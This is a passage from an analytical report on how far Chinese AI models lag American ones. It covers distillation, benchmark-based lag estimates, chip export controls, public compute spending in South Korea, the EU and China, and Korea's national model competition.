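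If distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, Chinese models trained mainly on data from after September should lag several months further behind than their predecessors did. The added lag should be greatest in reasoning, programming and long multi-step tasks, which Anthropic says the distillers targeted. It should also be greater for Alibaba, the largest alleged distiller, than for ByteDance. If the lag instead stays the same through the next two rounds of releases, including in these skills, distillation probably mattered less than the American government believes.

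If a developer ran short of new data in October and needs three months to train a model, the first results are unlikely before early 2027. Even that model may get a good deal of its ability from Claude, because developers still have the transcripts they collected earlier. Those transcripts lose value only as newer American models gain abilities that older ones lacked.

Distillers can also turn to other models. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that a fall in attacks on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that distillers have stopped using other providers. Zhipu had already given up on Fable once because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Chinese developers can also learn from one another. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so a rival can run it as a teacher and read its output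 probabilities without an account at an American company. If one company got good data out of Claude before the autumn, the others may still benefit from it.

The test is even harder to interpret because the United States tightened its rules on chips and overseas computing only weeks after the new defences were introduced. The problem is greatest for Moonshot, which rents compute abroad. A developer with enough chips of its own in China would be a clearer test.

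## Whether the gap is closing

Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the American frontier. The gap was more than a year in spring 2024. It then fell, and has since gone up and down without clearly shrinking further. Observers have to measure this gap to judge how the new chip rules and distillation defences affect Chinese developers.

### Turning test scores into months

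Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them, so researchers first put the results on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for general ability. As scaling01 explains, each model gets a single capability number. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise around that level. The expected score is

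1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Software then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. For instance, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 88% and one with 155 should score 95%. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

Researchers measure the lag by finding when the leaders first reached the follower's present level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. By 28 May no open-weight model in Epoch AI's data had scored higher, and the lag had grown to more than six months. Because the lag grows every day until the follower releases a better model, an average over several months is more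 informative than a figure from launch day.

The answer also depends on what counts as a tie. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model's lead was statistically significant. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

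### The measurements side by side

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to December 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the shortest lag was four months. The longest was 14 months, from the release of the original GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. When the data ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

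The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It performed like GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It came closest to the leading models in math and did worse in abstract reasoning, software and hacking.

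Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but the paper covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it ran fewer of them. Still, the longer lag there would be expected if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

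| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models, five subject areas | About 8 |
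| AISI | Most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4–7 |

These bodies also disagree about the trend. AISI's estimate of the lag fell, while CAISI concluded that Chinese models were losing ground. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The Decoder reports that the gap between the two countries on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. CAISI belongs to a government that restricts China's access to chips, but its estimate of eight months is only two months longer than Epoch AI's under the stricter rule.

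By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with American and Chinese models taking turns at the top, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Stanford compared scores and did not estimate a lag in months, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

At Gundlach and colleagues' growth rate of 14-fold a year, a follower four months behind has 2.4 times less effective compute than the leaders, and one eight months behind has 5.8 times less. Both figures are well below the tenfold difference in physical compute, so followers do better than their chips alone would allow.

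### What people concluded from Kimi K3

Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on 12. Many people that month took a few of K3's strong results as proof that China had caught up. Moonshot itself claimed only that K3 came close to Fable and GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

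The choice of benchmarks also favoured K3. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to use software tools to carry out tasks. None tested hacking, biology or long documents, and they included very little hard mathematics.

Early outside results were also good. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came first in a contest run by the testing company Arena, in which people vote on web pages built by models. Its rating was 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

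On the day of the announcement, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. The next day, Axios ran a less cautious headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, one technology executive said that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

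But harder tests soon showed K3 well behind the best American models. K3 solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American institutes on 23 July, reports that K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 used none of them to gain full control of the program, while the best American models did so with about 20.

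K3 was still an advance. It beat GLM-5.2 in both hacking tests and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. From early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5, about the level American developers had reached in February or March. That is a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, near the short end of the estimates for that year. The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

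### November and December 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models' scores at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was around 3% by October.

On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving K3 more training after pretraining. It scored 55 and came fourth on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

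Five weeks later, Moonshot's position looked much worse. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and then K3.1 Pro with 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

Part of this 18-point gap came from new American models, and part came from Artificial Analysis making its index harder. K3.1 Pro lost 8 points between October and late November without any announced change to the model. K3's score had similarly dropped earlier, from 57 at launch to 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*, which used a later version of the index. Comparing scores from different months is therefore misleading unless they use the same version.

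Estimates of the gap in months changed less. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware warns that limits on chips and distillation could extend the Chinese lag to nine months.

The newest figures, from 4 December, are more favourable to Moonshot but harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model on the Progress Index, but doesn't name that model. It also puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro scores 47, so the leaders would be at 58 or 59, well below Fable 5.2's score. The 18-point gap is the safer figure because both models are named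 and their scores are given.

Followers are also catching up with one another. Among models small enough to run on a personal computer, the new Inkling 2 Mini from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab scored 20, the same as a Qwen model that Alibaba had released several months earlier.

### Why the figures disagree

How far behind a model appears depends partly on the choice of tests. According to scaling01, tool-using tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July. K3 was good at both, which helps explain why its lag looked so short on that index. According to Raschka, the autumn version gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Weaknesses in science therefore lower a model's score more than they did in July.

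**Tuning to benchmarks.** Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as normal practice at many labs, which often buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Tuning makes the gap look smaller than it is only if followers do more of it than leaders. Epoch AI thinks they probably do, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI's use of private tests may be one reason it rated DeepSeek V4-Pro lower than DeepSeek did.

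A single test can noticeably change a model's score on an index. K3 scored 12.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming and other work at a computer's command line, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. EconoTimes reports a score of 67.2% for K3.1 Pro three months later. Since the test makes up a tenth of the index, that improvement alone would add more than 5 points to the index score. The test score alone doesn't show whether Moonshot made the model much better at such work in general or trained it closely for this kind of test.

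Scores bunch near the top of a benchmark, so easy tests can make the gap between models look smaller. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, models with capabilities of 150 and 155 score 88% and 95%, a difference of 7 points. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 152.5 and the same slope, the same two models score 38% and 62%, a difference of 24 points. K3 scored 85% on an older version of Terminal-Bench, so a better model had little room to pull ahead of it there. A gap of 3% on easy tests and one of 18 points on hard tests can therefore reflect much the same difference in ability.

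**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected customers did. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. Measuring the lag from the June release instead of from February makes it up to three and a half months shorter. Chinese developers also have their models before the public does, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month.

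### A gap in points and a gap in months

Suppose a follower always stays 8 ECI points behind, the average difference Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. If the leaders gain 16 points a year, they were at the follower's level half a year ago:

8 ÷ 16 × 12 = 6 months

Now suppose the leaders speed up to 24 points a year and the follower speeds up just as much. Once the leaders have kept up the new pace for four months, the lag is

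8 ÷ 24 × 12 = 4 months

The lag has fallen by a third, but the follower's models are no closer in ability. Some of the improvement AISI measured may have happened this way, because the leaders' hacking skills advanced rapidly over the same period.

The lag can also hide a growing gap. If the leaders speed up to 24 points a year but the follower stays at 16, the gap grows by 8 points a year. The last column of the table shows how long the follower needs to reach the leaders' current level.

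| Months since the leaders sped up | Gap in points | Lag in months | Months to reach the leaders' current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

For the first six months the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still reaching scores that the leaders reached at their old speed. By the end of that time the gap in points has grown by half, which anyone tracking only the lag would miss.

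The rates of progress in July 2026 make this a realistic worry. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, while Zhipu was gaining 16 and Moonshot 14. Although K3 was only about five months behind, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not reach the level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. On Moonshot's trend alone, they would reach it in late December 2026. Both projections came before the new distillation defences and chip rules, which make the later date more likely.

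## Whether public money can buy enough compute

Some developers, as in South Korea, lack compute mainly because they can't afford the chips on sale. Public money solves that problem right away. China's main problem is that sellers may not supply the chips its developers want, even when they have the money. State funding can solve this only slowly, because the government has to build up its own chip industry.

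### What South Korea plans to buy

South Korea wants 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips for a state-backed model that would compete with the best Chinese open-weight models. The 2027 budget plan, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, sets aside 3.85 trillion won for the chips, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. The government's total investment in the project is 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. At that exchange rate, the chips would cost $2.85 billion, or about $285,000 each.

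That is a surprisingly high price. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* cites industry estimates of $5–7 million for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, or $69,000–97,000 per chip. The rack price excludes networking and cooling, but they don't seem to explain the difference. In July Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the chips alone would cost about 3.5 trillion won, the Korean news agency Newspim reported.

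Rising prices for memory and storage may explain part of it. OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정* reports that they had already made Korea's 2026 purchase more expensive. That programme costs 2.08 trillion won for 9,704 chips, mostly of an older type, or about $159,000 each. If Korea could buy the new chips at the estimated rack price, the same budget would cover at least 29,000 of them, not counting networking and cooling.

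### How it compares with a leading American site

The Rubin chip performs 35 quadrillion operations a second in ordinary ("dense") calculations, according to Tom's Hardware. This figure is for 4-bit numbers. Assuming that the chip runs half as fast on the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI uses for comparisons, all 10,000 chips together would reach

10,000 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ = 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations a second

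or about as much as 88,000 H100s. A planned Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin chips needs 140 megawatts, about 5 kilowatts per chip, so the Korean chips would need about 51 megawatts.

If the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could supply

1.75 × 10²⁰ × 0.25 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table compares the purchase with two existing sites. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Anthropic and Cursor. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of Huawei's main sites. The figures for their capacity, power and cost come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

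| | South Korea's planned chips | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100 equivalents) | 88,000 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power (megawatts) | 51 | 170 | 946 |
| Cost (billions of dollars) | 2.85 | 6.4 | 35.8 |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | $32,000 | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

Korea would get 8% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 has. It would pay about the same per unit of compute, even though its chips are a generation newer and should provide compute more cheaply. Epoch AI's cost figures also cover whole sites, while Korea may have to pay extra for buildings.

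Still, this is a lot of compute for a follower. It would be nearly 50 times what the best-supported team in Korea's current model competition gets (735 Nvidia B200 chips). Ninety days of it would supply 35 times the estimated pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developers would need most of their compute for experiments, as others do, but even a tenth of a year's supply would come to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 times the V4-Pro estimate. So if the Korean model falls short of the Chinese ones, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of chips for the final training run.

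Matching the leading companies would take much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 19 times what Korea plans to buy. Companies in the Korean project must match the government's investment. If they spent their share the same way, the project would have about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 compute.

Korea may also have to wait for its chips, even when it has the money to buy them. Nvidia is likely to supply the largest technology companies first, according to ZDNet Korea's *'베라루빈' 확보 속도전* (2026), and officials have tried to negotiate earlier delivery. The 2,016 Vera Rubin chips in the 2026 purchase should come into service in stages from the first half of 2027.

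### Europe's seven gigafactories

The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. At $1.16 to the euro, that is about $35 billion for all seven, almost exactly what SpaceXAI spent on one site, Colossus 2.

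Each gigafactory would cost about $5 billion, which would buy the equivalent of 155,000 H100s at Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute. That is nearly twice the Korean purchase, and newer chips may provide more compute for the same money. But several American sites will be much larger by the time the gigafactories open. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, according to Epoch AI.

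Splitting the money between seven sites does little harm to experiments, smaller training runs or serving users. It does more harm to a very large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between distant sites are slower than those within one building. The plan would therefore suit many European developers working separately better than an attempt to build one frontier model. Von der Leyen also said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, so she doesn't present the gigafactories as sufficient.

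### China's state money

China spends on a larger scale. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) followed in 2025. The chip fund's third phase could pay for a site like Colossus 2 if China could buy the chips, but its purpose is to finance companies that might one day make them.

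The Chinese state has also become a common investor in AI companies. Investors with links to the government took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. The figures count deals, so they don't show how much of the money came from the state. Total investment in Chinese AI deals was only $10–11 billion a year from 2024, less than half its 2021 peak.

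DeepSeek raised over $7 billion in June 2026, after refusing outside money for years. On 19 May, Lazarus had described the deal as done, with the Big Fund as lead investor. Two days later, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the fund was still in talks to lead the deal. Neither report gives the size of the fund's share.

Moonshot's new investors include the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group. Moonshot could also attract a good deal of private money. The venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led the funding round. In total, Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion between January and May.

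Chinese state money partly replaces foreign investment that the American and Chinese governments restrict. The United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency told the developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American investment without its approval.

For developers that already have money, state investors' computing power may be more useful than their funding. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that such investors increasingly bring access to compute and data, and that China Mobile could give Moonshot a more stable supply. But this would move existing chips from one user to another, so it would help Moonshot without increasing the compute China uses, unless the chips would otherwise have been idle.

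### How many chips China can make

American export controls limit both chip sales to China and which machines Chinese chipmakers can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

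The worst bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips have high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half of all its chips that year use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

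The processors are also hard to make. SMIC, the foundry that makes most of them, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and China is unlikely to have its own before 2030. Blablová and Rahman reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025) that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. A later estimate by the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, puts the share of SMIC's chips that work at 26%.

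Subsidies can cover the cost of the faulty chips and pay for more memory factories, but they can't quickly replace ASML's machines. Blablová and Rahman expect each obstacle to take years to overcome, even with massive subsidies.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030 if China increased its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and enough to equip several developers as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. State funding could therefore end the worst of the shortage within a few years but still leave Chinese developers with far fewer chips than American ones.

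The shortage affects individual sites such as Horinger, which has 81,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, but Horinger needs 18% as much power. It has roughly 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger, at about 130,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus 2 should already have 1.8 million a year earlier, so the ratio would hardly change.

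Korea's purchase would provide slightly more capacity than Horinger for less than half the money, and would use less than a third of the power. A country that can buy from Nvidia gets much more compute for each dollar of public money than one that has to rely on Huawei.

### What DeepSeek can do with Huawei's chips

Chinese developers have found Huawei's chips more useful for running models than for training them, partly because of price. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT will cost around $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips can read the same amount of data from memory per second for each dollar. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time reading parameters and cached text from memory, so Huawei's weakness in calculation matters less than it does in training.

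Software is the other obstacle. Developers have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, since 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature and crashes more often. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek is still trying to use Huawei chips, and has been converting its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, Tom's Hardware reports. According to a leaked transcript discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's allocation is about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. If each B-series chip equals about 2.5 H100s, the allocation equals 10,000 H100s, or a ninth of Korea's planned purchase. This is only part of DeepSeek's compute, since it also uses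 Nvidia chips. But at Colossus 2's prices, $7 billion would buy more than 20 times as much compute as the Huawei allocation provides, so DeepSeek's money clearly buys less than it would in an open market.

Meituan, another Chinese company, may have got further. It claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is true, a large model can be trained without Nvidia chips, though the claim doesn't show how much extra time or engineering it took.

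Scarcity could also speed up Huawei's progress. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI developers pushed it to its limits and exposed its faults. Chinese developers who have no alternative may now do the same for Huawei. The government seems to want this. Regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. The rule guarantees customers for Huawei, in line with the infant-industry argument, but in the short run it makes the shortage worse for anyone who takes state money.

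### Renting and importing the chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could use some of their money to get around the shortage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress later put the figure at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Both estimates are very uncertain, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its own is right to within a factor of ten.

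The Institute for Progress expects China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of it on chips designed in the United States. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that rented foreign compute would make up a quarter of the total at the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't export to China. If so, these companies could get good chips, though fewer than they wanted and at the risk of losing them, and "unable to buy at any price" overstates their shortage.

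That risk became real in November 2026. The American licensing rule of 19 November covers any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report how they use the chips. The government issued the rule after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press story in ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

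Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so the limit of 750 chips would still allow a developer to repeat the run in about five months on chips of about the same speed. V4-Pro took three times as much training compute, so repeating its run at that speed would take more than a year. The rule therefore leaves room for experiments and smaller models but makes the largest runs hard to do abroad without a licence.

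Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed a release because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. If both are right, chips are sitting unused near customers who have the money to rent them. It is too early to measure the full effect, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the outcome depends on how many licences the American government grants.

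The US government could ease the shortage faster than any Chinese subsidy. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider applications to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The council argues for keeping the export controls, but opponents could use the same comparison.

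### What else the money has to buy

Electricity costs little compared with chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 51-megawatt site would use about $45 million of electricity a year, less than 2% of what Korea expects to pay for the chips. Getting enough power to the right place is harder than paying for it. Bae expects Korea's AI data centres to need 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and more than 15 by 2035, and wants more nuclear and renewable power to supply them. China, by contrast, has plenty of power but is short of chips.

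Korea also plans to spend 800 billion won on about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. That is $590 per million tokens, nearly 12 times what Anthropic charges for Fable's output. The price makes sense only if the data contain something that a developer can't get from existing models or the open web, such as expert work or licensed material.

The same budget has much less for people, with 25 billion won (about $18.5 million) for a programme to train or attract frontier AI researchers. At the $350,000 a year that junior researchers earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, this would pay 53 people for a year. The companies in the project will also pay their own staff, so the total will be higher. Even 300 researchers at that salary would cost $105 million a year, 4% of the price of the chips. A government that can afford the chips can also afford the researchers, but it has to persuade them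 to come, and few people have trained a model on 10,000 chips.

### Whether the chips keep their value

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, less computing power than Korea's 10,000 chips would provide. But the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. By November 2027, when Korea may have its chips running, the QTS data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s. Korea's capacity would have fallen from 8% of the largest site's to 2.5%. American sites are also using more power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice Colossus 2's present level.

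Keeping up would require new purchases every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year and their cost 1.9-fold. If Korea's spending rose as fast as that cost, it would grow from $2.85 billion in 2027 to $5.4 billion in 2028 and $10.3 billion in 2029. The 2029 figure is more than the science ministry's entire AI budget for 2027, 9.4 trillion won ($7 billion). Japan's government has set initial funding for its Rubin site at ¥387.3 billion, but any increase towards the target of ¥1 trillion over five years depends on annual reviews.

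The chips would remain useful in the meantime. Anthropic, a leading developer, still uses Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. Better methods also get more out of old chips. The two estimates for shared progress put efficiency gains at 1.57-fold and 2.8-fold a year. At those rates, after two years Korea's 10,000 chips could do what 25,000 to 78,000 could have done at the start.

So the purchase quickly loses value for keeping up with the American leaders, but much more slowly for building useful models. Korea's stated target is the best Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers also have to find more compute every year, and American restrictions may slow them down. A cluster that falls further behind Colossus 2 every month could still keep Korea level with DeepSeek, which can't import the same chips.

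## What state-funded programmes have produced

Public money can buy chips, but developers still have to use them to train good models. South Korea offers the best evidence of whether they can, because its government set a numerical target in advance and compared several teams on the same tests.

### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to build a national model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the five teams in the first round. The science ministry let the teams use state-owned chips and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left.

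The ministry planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. It dropped NC AI because of its score and Naver because it had used part of a Chinese model. The ministry then opened an extra place, but Naver and NC AI didn't want it. Neither did Kakao and KT, which had not been among the original five, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026). An industry insider quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) said many companies saw little to gain relative to the risk. Motif Technologies, another start-up, took the place in February.

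### What counts as built from scratch

According to Digital Today's *From Scratch Debate Shakes Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, Naver's model used a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver took the encoder's weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

People in the industry pointed to how closely the two sets of weights matched, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which for two lists of weights a and b is

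Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when one list is a scaled-up copy of the other. It can mislead when all the weights are close to the same value. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rise and fall in different places. The second measure, Pearson correlation, subtracts each list's average first and gives −0.5 for the same lists. Naver's encoder reportedly scored high on both measures, which is hard to explain without copying.

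The ministry let teams use published designs, but they had to reset the weights and retrain on data they had obtained themselves, according to The Asia Business Daily. Naver had kept the encoder's weights unchanged, so it failed this test even though the encoder's licence allowed the use. Naver replied that the encoder was a compatible tool it could replace with its own. Critics answered that a model's weights hold what it has learned, so Naver had borrowed part of another model's intelligence. The Asia Business Daily reported that Naver would have advanced on scores alone.

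The rule makes sense if the aim is to have engineers who can build every part of a model and know what data went into it. It does less for security of supply, since Naver already has the encoder's weights. The rule also removed one of the country's most experienced developers from the competition. Checking weights can't reveal whether a team trained its model on text generated by a foreign model.

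### Third place, for a country

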